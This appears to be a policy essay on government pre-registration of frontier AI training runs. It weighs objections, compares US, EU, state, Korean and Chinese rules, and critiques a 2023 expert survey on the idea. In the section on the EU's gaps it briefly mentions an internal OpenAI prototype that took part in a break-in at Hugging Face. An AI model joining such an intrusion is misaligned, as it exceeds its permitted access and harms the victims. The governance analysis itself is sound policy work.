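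The authority could also easily have overestimated how much the delay slowed Anthropic down. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. To measure the real slowdown, the authority would need accounts of how Anthropic used all its chips, like those Dean and Larsen propose.

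### Does notice matter without powers, or without good forecasts?

Critics can reasonably object that notice changes nothing if the government can't act on it. David Karpf made a similar point about Anthropic's plan for independent monitoring, which Amodei had likened to banking supervision. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he replied that bank regulators have an effect only because they can impose serious penalties. Congressman Don Beyer criticised the June executive order for its "absence of clear guidance on how identified threats would be addressed" (quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*).

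The best reply is that a government can do a lot without any power over the run. It can warn hospitals and banks about a model that is likely to be good at hacking, repair its own systems and recruit testers. It can also write a better law if it knows what companies are planning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei defends earlier transparency laws on roughly these grounds, as measures that keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction, but adds that they "are not enough". The same seems true of registration. A law that also required developers to answer questions and meet a security standard would mostly resolve the objection, but Karpf's criticism would be fair if no official had a duty to read the register.

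A second difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities from a training plan, so a decision to refuse permission would be based on a guess. The uncertainty hardly matters for preparing tests, since the authority would want to test every very large model for hacking and biological weapons capabilities anyway.

A government could avoid some of these guesses by making its decisions during and after training, when it has test results. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), Amodei suggests blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland sees more promise in capping the compute that companies use for AI research, and thinks disputed judgments about particular models are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing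 risk. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Giving governments that power would change who makes the decision, but would not make it less uncertain.

### Competition, leaks and cost

Publishing plans for training runs could make companies race. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that saw a competitor's start date might therefore well bring its own run forward. Keeping the filings confidential until release removes most of this danger, but a government could still react to them, for example by urging a favoured company to catch up.

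Secrecy also has a disadvantage, because companies might be more willing to slow down if they knew others were doing the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a game in which a player who cooperates alone does badly. Anthropic has said that a pause would need a credible way to show that the leading companies had slowed (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of one-off decisions (Fortune, 2026). With the companies' consent, an authority could confirm that none of them had registered a run above an agreed size, without revealing anyone's plans.

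Leaks are harder to rule out. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) advises AI companies to control carefully what they share with the US government, even under a voluntary scheme. A leaked filing would be less dangerous than a leaked model, because it would reveal a training plan but not provide a working system. Keeping the form short and putting site and security details in a separate annex would reduce the damage further, but not eliminate the risk.

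Filing costs little for runs of this size. If the example developer's staff spent 200 hours on the form at $150 an hour, it would cost $30,000, or about 0.02% of the chips' $127 million cost. If the developer then had to wait a month with its chips idle, the delay would cost over two thousand times as much as the filing. A law can reduce the cost of the delay by letting the notice period run while the developer is still installing chips and preparing data.

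A high threshold exempts small experiments, but registration could still discourage unusual large ones. A team may hesitate to change its method halfway through if the change requires an amendment and a new wait. The law should therefore let training continue while the authority reviews an amendment, unless the change creates a serious new danger. A university consortium just above the threshold would also find compliance harder than a large company would, and a standard form and some help from the authority would solve only part of that problem.

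### Political control over computing

The most serious objection is that registration could gradually give politicians control over who may train a large model. The technology investor David Sacks has said that Amodei wants "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is a good answer to the fear that regulation will ruin the industry, but it doesn't address the concern that officials will use their powers to reward friends and punish critics.

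Recent events in the United States give some grounds for that fear. President Trump took office promising to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In August 2026 the government met leading AI companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported that it kept the rules private and that smaller companies were unhappy about this. A company that doesn't know the rules can't tell whether officials are treating it fairly.

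The law can make abuse harder. It could let the developer start if it hears nothing by a short deadline, require written reasons for any objection, and let a court review the objection quickly. The authority could publish how often it objects and to what kinds of runs. Only the legislature should be able to lower the threshold sharply or add a power to refuse permission. Amodei also wants a "well-defined administrative process" for blocking models, to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions.

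Even so, an official who wants to harass a company can do a lot with questions and inspections alone. A register would also make licensing easier to introduce, because the government would already have the forms, the staff and a list of everyone who trains very large models. Some supporters, including Belfield, see that as an advantage. Opponents of licensing can ask for strict limits in the first law, but a later legislature can remove them.

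## How existing laws compare with the proposal

Five questions help distinguish pre-registration from laws that only resemble it: what the developer registers, what triggers the duty, when the filing is due, who receives it, and what may follow. Under the 2023 proposal, a developer would have to register a planned training run with a public authority before it starts, and the run's size would trigger the duty. As of early December 2026, no US federal or EU law requires all of this, nor do the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it can require a developer to notify the European Commission before training begins. The United States had a similar duty from October 2023 to January 2025, and some companies told the government about planned runs.

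### The US duty to report planned training

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models (Federal Register, 2023). These are models that have at least tens of billions of parameters, have a wide range of uses, and could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

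The companies had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who held the finished weights, how they guarded them, and how the models did in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Planned training was one item on this list, most of which concerned existing models.

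The order set temporary thresholds until the department could define its own. These were 10²⁶ operations and, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, 10²³, which is a thousand times lower. The example cluster of 50,000 chips would pass the lower threshold in under an hour and a half. A separate biological threshold makes sense for a register because a small run on genetic sequences may be more dangerous than a much larger one on web pages, and a single compute threshold would miss the smaller run.

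The thresholds were carelessly worded in the past tense, covering any model that "was trained" with that much computation. A company planning its first run above 10²⁶ could have argued that it had no such model yet and so had nothing to report, even though the same section asked for its plans.

The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. Their owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, even if they planned no training run. The example cluster has half that peak, so its owner would not have had to report it.

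The order also required the department to propose a rule for foreign developers that used American cloud providers. The provider would have to report the existence of any such customer's training run above 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of that size, and identify the customer. This rule resembles the check on large cloud customers described earlier, but it would have left out American customers, who were supposed to report for themselves.

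### What companies actually reported

On 26 January 2024, just within the deadline, the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models, according to its later draft rule in the Federal Register.

The best evidence of the result is one sentence in the Commerce Department's October 2024 press release *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The department wrote that companies had notified it of their red-team results, "their plans to train powerful models", and the large clusters they owned. It didn't name the companies, say how many there were, or describe any of the plans.

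In September 2024 the US Department of Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models or clusters, all of them technology companies with ample resources. It also said the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If so, most of what companies could report at the 10²⁶ threshold concerned unfinished models, which makes the reports unusually relevant to pre-registration.

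They are still weak evidence of how well pre-registration would work. The press release celebrated the order's first year, and the department had a strong incentive to present the reporting as a success. It doesn't show how far ahead the companies reported, how accurate their reports were, or whether any official acted differently as a result. But a government did ask several of the world's leading developers for training plans and get some, with no public sign that the request disrupted their work.

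### The 2024 draft rule

The department's September 2024 proposal would have made the one-off survey a permanent, regular requirement. It covered runs planned for the next six months, which fixed the problem of past-tense wording. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Its definition of a company expressly included universities and research centres, making it broader than the 2023 survey statement, which concerned only AGI labs. The department planned to address the lower biological threshold in a separate survey.

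The first filing would have been little more than an email identifying the planned activity. The department would then have sent questions about the training, security, test results and ownership of the weights. The company would have had 30 days to answer, then 14 days to complete an incomplete answer or seven to clarify an unclear one, with extensions possible.

Under these deadlines, a short run could be almost over before the developer had to answer the department's questions. The quarterly notices were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October, so the example developer would have given 87 days' notice if it had settled on its run by 15 January. If it had decided later, it could have waited until 15 April, three days after the run started. If the department had then sent its questions on 22 April, the answers would have been due on 22 May, two days before the end of pre-training.

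The draft also had no rule for adding runs together. The example developer's pre-training and post-training might count as one run above 10²⁶ or as two runs, each below it. A developer that preferred not to report would have counted them as two.

The department estimated that reporting would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or $50,000 at $150 an hour. The estimate covers reporting on test results and clusters as well as planned runs, so a form about training runs alone would presumably cost less.

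### The end of the US rules

The draft was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order it depended on. *House Document 119-28* (2025), the White House's formal notice to Congress, records that he did so through Executive Order 14148 of 20 January 2025, his first day in office.

The system depended on an executive order, so one signature was enough to end it. Its legal basis was also contested. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the Defense Production Act did not authorise some of the order's provisions, and that earlier presidents used the Act for tangible supply and production problems. The department answered that the armed forces would need advanced AI and had to know which models were safe and secure enough to use.

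That answer is reasonable for some of the information, such as how companies protect their models. But a register meant mainly to protect the public would have a firmer legal basis if Congress passed a law for that purpose. A later president then couldn't abolish the register alone.

### The EU's two-week notice

The AI Act has a broader legal basis and a lower threshold. It imposes extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities are among the most advanced and could cause serious harm across the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the current law, a model is presumed to have such capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The example model, at 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about ten times that threshold. Because the Act counts cumulative compute, the developer can't avoid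 the extra duties by calling pre-training and post-training separate runs.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The second alternative makes the article resemble pre-registration, because a company can know that it will cross the threshold long before it does.

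Recital 112 of the EU AI Act says only that providers can know whether a model will meet the compute threshold "before the training is completed", since they have to plan the run and allocate computing resources in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that providers should estimate the total compute before they start the large pre-training run, and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. If the estimate is under it, they should keep monitoring the actual and expected total in case the planned run grows.

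If the example developer finishes its estimate on 1 February 2027, the notice is due by 15 February, eight weeks before training starts. If it finishes the estimate on 5 April, the notice is due by 19 April, a week after training starts. Either date would comply with the guidelines as long as the company doesn't delay without reason. The Act therefore often leads to notice before training but doesn't guarantee it, and a company that wants to give the Commission less time can make its formal estimate late.

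A developer might put off notifying the European Commission until the model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. At the planned speed that would happen late on 17 April, less than six days into the run, so the notice would be due on 1 May. The developer would probably fail to justify the delay, because it could hardly claim not to know that a run planned for 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP would pass 10²⁵. But the Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even if the developer waited, the Commission would hear about the run more than three weeks before pre-training ended.

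### What the EU notice contains and what follows

The European Commission requires little information: a compute estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it. The example developer would report 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP and attach its calculation. The guidelines don't list the start date, the site, the types of data or the security measures among the required details, though these would let an authority prepare for the run.

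A company that disputes its classification would tell the Commission much more about its planned model than one that accepts the classification, which may send only two technical items. To argue that a model over the threshold doesn't present systemic risk, the company should provide the model's actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the architecture, number of parameters, data processing, training techniques and expected use of tools.

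Such disputes may become common because the compute threshold is fixed, while the Act compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP was near the frontier in 2023 but is now far behind Grok 4, which used 5 × 10²⁶, so its developer would have a decent case. The Commission considers both benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept safeguards as evidence that a model is safe, because it regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. The company's duties continue while the Commission decides.

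These duties are more substantial than the notice. The provider has to assess and reduce systemic risks, test the model, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The duties cover the model's whole life, which the Commission takes to begin when the large pre-training run starts. In the example, the model crosses the threshold in the first week, so the duties would apply during nearly all of its training. The Commission also has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

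The Act doesn't require the company to wait for an answer before it trains, so Article 52 imposes a duty to notify, not a licensing requirement. A company that fails to notify can still have its model designated and can be fined. The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, more than twice the cost of the chips for the example run.

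These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, just before the fines began, through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The Commission's online copy of the Act, current to 27 July, marks the omnibus's changes and shows none in Articles 51 and 52, so the threshold is still 10²⁵. In the months before enforcement began, the regulatory news service MLex reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Article 51 lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, without new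 legislation.

### Models that the EU may not hear about

Article 52 applies to developers that want customers in Europe, even if they are based in California or Beijing. The location of the chips doesn't matter, which solves some of the problems with training runs in several countries. But the article doesn't cover models that aren't offered in Europe, including some for which advance notice would be most useful.

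The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (annotated text, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission's FAQ likewise refers to notifying the Commission about models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that intends from the start to keep a model in its own laboratory would therefore have a good argument that it need not notify the Commission. OpenAI's internal prototype, which took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, is the kind of model that could fall outside the notice requirement.

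The exclusion is limited, because the Commission counts a model as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that makes a bank's lending decisions would clearly count, but it is much less clear whether a model that helps engineers write the code for next year's model would. A company that later decides to release its research model would also have to notify the Commission then, perhaps months after training. The 2023 proposal avoids this gap because it applies to runs above a certain size, whatever the company intends to do with the model.

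### California, New York and Illinois

US states have regulated some of what the federal government has left unregulated, but their laws cover companies, finished models and incidents much more than planned training runs.

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, comes closest to the proposal in name. The state opened a registration portal under the act on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by 1 January 2027. A new state office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, runs the scheme. The companies must also publish safety frameworks and transparency reports on their models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million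 for later ones.

Under these duties, a developer registers itself rather than each training run. If Example AI Ltd earns $600 million a year, New York will know by January that the company builds frontier models, but the company wouldn't have to tell the state that a run starts on 12 April. If it earns $400 million, it doesn't have to register at all, even for a run of the same size.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't have to notify the state of that plan. The largest developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic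 risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could reveal something about unreleased models, which most other laws don't cover, but only when there is a model to assess.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Chip Dispatch, its requirements are similar to California's but also include independent safety audits. An auditor who sees a company's internal records might well learn about a coming run, but passing an audit does not amount to telling the government about it in advance.

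A state register could easily become a pre-registration system, since the companies, the office and the penalties are already in place. New York would mainly have to require companies to update their entries before each large run. For now, a company that complies with all three laws can start a training run of any size without telling any of the three states beforehand.

### South Korea and China

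South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses a training-compute threshold, set by government decree, to determine which systems are subject to the heaviest duties. Companies responsible for these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. This covers more of the development process than a rule about release does, but it doesn't require companies to submit a plan with a start date, as a register would.

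China has the longest experience with compulsory filing. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilise people. These requirements depend on the service and its possible effect on society, so they apply to a small model behind a popular chatbot but not to an enormous model that stays inside a laboratory. This is nearly the reverse of the 2023 proposal, under which registration depends only on the size of the training run, regardless of how many people will use the model.

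### The US federal framework of 2026

The Trump administration returned to the question as a cybersecurity issue in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new avenue of attack.

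The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which they can help choose. That limited release may come well before the public one.

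The framework's designation depends on test results, so a developer needs a model to test. That model could still be "under development", for example if it has finished pre-training but not reinforcement learning. The example developer would have nothing to submit before 12 April. Participation is voluntary, and the framework has no compute threshold and no duty to report planned runs.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing or releasing AI models. That list doesn't include a simple duty to notify, but the order doesn't create one either, so an agency that wanted one would need legal authority from another source.

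Little is known about how the framework works in practice. A White House official said in early August that it was ready by its deadline and that talks about next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The administration still hadn't published it in mid-October. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) writes that this leaves unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies may still share models with foreign governments.

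Conner's full title calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system, while the order itself calls it voluntary. Both can be partly right, because a company may feel unable to refuse a government that buys its products and controls its access to foreign markets. The terms are secret, so it is hard to judge whether companies feel this pressure. Any such pressure applies to models that are nearly ready for release, so it does little to help the government prepare for a training run that hasn't started.

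### The October 2026 disclosure proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a different kind of report, in which companies would have to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The group published the proposal while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working on the government's relationship with AI developers.

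A report on how a company uses AI in its research can cover something that a filing about a training run could miss. Two companies might register identical runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, although people designed one and AI agents designed most of the other. The second company may be closer to having models that improve their successors with little human help, but compute, dates and data types wouldn't show that. A report on AI use, however, need not include the date or size of the company's next run. The two kinds of report would work well together, perhaps with an extra field in the registration form for the share of the design and coding that AI did. The proposal is not law.

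### The answers side by side

The first row of the table gives the 2023 proposal for comparison.

| Regime and status | What the developer files | Trigger | When it is due | Who receives it | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration, as proposed in 2023 | A planned training run | Size of the run; no figure given | Before the run | An "appropriate state actor" | Not specified |
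| US Executive Order 14110; revoked January 2025 | Current and planned training, security, ownership of weights, test results | 10²⁶ operations; 10²³ for mainly biological data | On an ongoing basis; first survey in January 2024 | Commerce Department | Use in policy and defence planning; no power to stop a run |
| US Commerce Department draft, 2024; never final | Notice of current and planned runs, then answers to questions | A run above 10²⁶ operations, now or within six months | 15 January, April, July and October | Bureau of Industry and Security | Questions, with 30 days to answer |
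| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52; in force | Compute estimate and how the company made it | More than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, reached or expected | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing it will be reached | European Commission | Risk and security duties, public listing; fines for failing to notify |
| New York RAISE Act; registration due by 1 January 2027 | Registration of the company; incident reports | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Once by the deadline; incidents within 72 hours | New state AI office | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
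| California SB 53; in force | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments; public safety framework | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; some duties only for the largest companies | Incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; the public | Civil penalties |
| Illinois SB 315; from 2027 | Similar to California, plus independent audits | Frontier development | No notice of planned runs among the reported duties | Auditors, among others | Compliance audits |
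| US Executive Order 14409; voluntary | Access to a model for testing | Score on classified tests of hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Federal agencies | Joint choice of early users; no licensing power |

Apart from the first row, only the Commerce draft and the AI Act call for information about training that hasn't started and set a compute threshold that clearly covers it. The Commerce draft called for much more information than the AI Act but never became law. The AI Act is in force and carries real fines, but it calls for very little information.

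To turn Article 52 into full pre-registration, the EU would have to require notice a fixed number of days before the start, ask for the dates, site, data and security measures, and cover models that stay inside the company. The Commission could partly address the timing through its guidelines. Recital 112 already connects a provider's knowledge to when it allocates computing resources. If the guidelines started the two weeks when a company reserves its chips, the example developer might have to notify in January instead of April. The Commission could also invite companies to add a start date and an emergency contact. Covering purely internal models would be harder, because the Act itself excludes them and only the European Parliament and the member states can change that.

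## The 2023 survey of AGI safety and governance experts

When Schuett and colleagues asked experts about pre-registration in spring 2023, none of the laws and orders in that table was in force. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks earlier. On 4 May, while the survey was open, US Vice President Kamala Harris invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to discuss the risks of AI. The experts had not yet seen any government try to collect training plans from these companies, and some may have changed their minds since.

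Of the 51 people who answered, 40 agreed that AGI labs should register large training runs in advance, but most of the other practices in the survey had more support.

### How the survey worked

Schuett and colleagues used a purposive sample, meaning they chose participants for their expertise instead of at random. They picked relevant sectors, then organisations within each sector, then experts within each organisation, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. They judged expertise by publications and role, but also considered who was likely to be available and willing to take part.

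The survey was sent to 92 people and 51 responded, a response rate of 55.4%, which is high for a survey of AI experts. The survey team sent reminders and also invited all 92 to a virtual workshop on 5 May about creating and implementing good practices. Twenty-one people attended, and the team reminded them during the workshop to fill in the survey.

Almost half of the respondents (25) worked at AGI labs. Thirteen worked in academia and 13 at think tanks or non-profits, though people could choose more than one sector. Nobody reported working in government, a notable gap for a question about registering with a public authority. Three people preferred not to state their sector.

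Thirty-three respondents, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Jason Matheny of RAND, let the team publish their names. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic. None gave OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta as an affiliation, although some of the 18 unnamed respondents may have worked at those companies. All of them answered in a personal capacity.

Respondents had to rate 30 of the 50 statements, including the one on pre-registration, and could skip the other 20. They rated about 45 statements each on average, and the median respondent took 11 minutes. That leaves less than 15 seconds per statement, even before subtracting the time spent reading definitions and answering questions about themselves. Respondents therefore had time to react to an idea, but not to think through how a register would work.

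### The answers on pre-registration

| Answer | Score | People | Share of all 51 | Score × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 2 | 19 | 37.3% | 38 |
| Somewhat agree | 1 | 21 | 41.2% | 21 |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 0 | 4 | 7.8% | 0 |
| Somewhat disagree | −1 | 3 | 5.9% | −3 |
| Strongly disagree | −2 | 2 | 3.9% | −4 |
| I don't know | none | 2 | 3.9% | none |

Adding the first two rows gives 40 people out of 51, or 78.4%. The mean agreement leaves out the two people who didn't know, because their answer has no score:

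mean agreement = (38 + 21 + 0 − 3 − 4) ÷ 49 = 52 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.06

The percentage and the mean therefore have different denominators. Among the 49 people who gave an opinion, 81.6% agreed.

The mean describes the group fairly well, because the most common answer was also "somewhat agree" (a score of 1) and only five experts disagreed at all.

### Compared with the other statements

On average, 85.2% of the experts agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean agreement score across all 50 statements was 1.39. A majority agreed with every statement except the one that labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models. Pre-registration had below-average support, and 9.8% disagreed with it, about twice the average share.

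Pre-registration ranked 43rd of 50 statements by mean agreement. This rank is fairly stable. If six of the 21 people who somewhat agreed had strongly agreed instead, the mean would have risen to 1.18 and the rank only to 40th. The ranking is slightly rough, though, because only 36 to 39 people answered each optional statement.

Schuett and colleagues later grouped the statements by topic, and pre-registration had the lowest mean of those on development. *New Survey*, which announced the results in June 2023, reported "overwhelming support" for many practices. The five it named were risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions and red teaming. The phrase "broad consensus" describes the survey's whole list of statements, so citing it as support for pre-registration in particular would be misleading.

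The statements below are the most useful ones to compare with the pre-registration statement. All 51 respondents had to answer them. The last three columns give the mean for each sector.

| AGI labs should... | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Disagreed | Mean | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs | 49 (96.1%) | 39 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
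| Assess risks before training powerful models | 48 (94.1%) | 40 | 3 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 47 (92.2%) | 38 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Increase the compute of their largest runs only gradually | 41 (80.4%) | 20 | 2 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Register large training runs in advance | 40 (78.4%) | 19 | 5 | 1.06 | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
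| Notify state actors before deploying powerful models | 37 (72.5%) | 13 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Forty experts strongly agreed that labs should assess risks before training a model, but only 19 strongly agreed that labs should register the run beforehand. Both steps happen before the model exists, so timing does not explain the lower support for registration. One difference is that a lab can assess risks without telling anyone outside the company.

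The statement about notifying a state actor before deployment got a similar response to the one about pre-registration. On each, three people somewhat disagreed and two strongly disagreed, and they may well have been the same five people. Pre-registration scored slightly higher, with three more people agreeing, but this doesn't show that the experts preferred earlier notice, because nobody asked them to choose between the two.

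The experts also don't seem to have objected to measures just because they would burden labs. 47 of them agreed that labs should pause development after finding a dangerous capability, which could cost a company far more than filing a notice. But labs would have to pause only in that case, whereas they would have to register every large run, including harmless ones.

### Labs, academia and civil society

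Support for pre-registration was highest among academics, with a mean of 1.64, followed by people from civil society, with 1.00. Staff at AGI labs, which would have to do the registering, had a mean of 0.87, close to "somewhat agree".

None of the differences between sectors on individual statements was statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, because 50 tests will probably produce a few differences by chance. If they ran one test per statement, the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the sectors held the same views) had to be below 0.001. With so few academics, even a real difference could easily miss that threshold, and the team warns that its tests may lack sensitivity. The data therefore don't establish that labs were more sceptical of pre-registration than academics, or that the two groups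 agreed.

The paper also gives different group sizes in its text (13 academics and 13 people from civil society) and its tables (11 of each). The tables may leave out people who chose more than one sector, though Schuett and colleagues don't explain the difference. For labs, one table gives 25 people for every statement, while another gives 23 for pre-registration because it excludes those who answered "I don't know". Only two people gave that answer, so both must have worked at labs.

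The groups are so small that if the two academics missing from the tables had strongly disagreed, the academic mean would have been 1.08 instead of 1.64, and most of the gap between academia and the labs would have disappeared.

The sectors' overall results have a similar problem. Schuett and colleagues report that lab staff agreed significantly more than academics across all the statements, with means of 1.54 and 1.16, and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly. But the means in their table, averaged over the 50 statements, are about 1.42 for labs and 1.45 for academia. The different group sizes may partly explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves it, it seems unwise to describe lab staff as keen on safety practices in general and reluctant only about those that involve the government.

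### Did the unnamed authority lower support?

Schuett and colleagues guess that respondents were unsure which state actor would be appropriate. This is plausible, since it is hard to endorse a filing without knowing whether it would go to a technical institute or an intelligence agency, but other results from the same survey count against their guess.

The statement on reporting accidents and near misses was just as vague about the "appropriate state actors", yet 49 of the 51 experts agreed with it, so an unnamed authority alone does not explain low support. The comparison is imperfect because that statement also included other labs as recipients and gave an incident database as an example, so respondents could picture something more specific.

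Confused respondents could also have chosen "I don't know". Thirteen did so when the survey asked whether labs should adopt "enterprise risk management", a term many of them probably hadn't seen before. Only two did so for pre-registration, and four were neutral. Someone unsure about the authority could still have picked "somewhat agree" as a cautious yes, so these counts don't rule the guess out.

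The sector means are a further difficulty. Academics had no more information about the authority than anyone else, but they rated pre-registration almost as highly as incident reporting (1.64 and 1.73). Lab staff rated incident reporting at 1.71 and pre-registration at only 0.87. If these differences are real, a better explanation might be that lab staff were willing to report incidents but less willing to report their plans, which are commercially sensitive. They may also have worried that registration would lead to licensing.

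The survey didn't collect respondents' reasons, so it can't show why some disagreed with pre-registration. The closest thing to an explanation comes from the workshop, where participants discussed obstacles to best practices in general. They mentioned pressure to race and the danger that a lab's disclosures about risks it had identified could be used against it in court. They also listed open questions, including how to set thresholds for large training runs and adjust them over time, and how to allow outside scrutiny without revealing sensitive information. All of these matter for a register, but they don't show why any particular respondent disagreed with one.

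### What the experts agreed to

The statement on pre-registration didn't include a date for adoption. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may have thought labs should adopt the practices immediately or within a year or two, and others only as AGI approached. Two respondents could both have strongly agreed even if one wanted a register in 2023 and the other in 2030.

The statement also didn't mention costs. An expert could easily support a register that cost the example developer $30,000 in paperwork but oppose one that also left its chips idle for a month at a cost of $67 million, and both registers would fit the statement's wording. Respondents also didn't have to weigh registration against other uses of a regulator's time, and it is easy to agree with 50 separate proposals when none of them takes money or staff from another.

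Reviewers raised the same problem in 2025. The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes evaluations of research, asked two people to assess the survey. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that both rated it highly and considered it valuable for policy. They also disclose a minor conflict of interest in the second evaluation. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns against treating abstract agreement as a sign of what would happen in practice. The reviewer asked, for example, whether respondents would still favour red teaming or outside audits if these significantly delayed a product. The same question applies to pre-registration with a waiting period.

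The second reviewer pointed out that the team took some of its statements from what labs were already doing or planning, so lab staff could be expected to agree with them. This probably inflated the scores of other statements more than that of pre-registration, because Schuett and colleagues don't mention any lab that was already registering its runs with a government. Part of the gap between pre-registration and the average could therefore be due to familiarity, since people may have found it easier to endorse something their company already did.

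Schuett and colleagues anticipated the objection about abstract wording, but called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug". They aimed to find ideas with broad support that others could make concrete and develop into standards or regulations. They wanted readers to treat the answers as views on the overall idea of each practice, with the reasons, methods and timing still open to debate.

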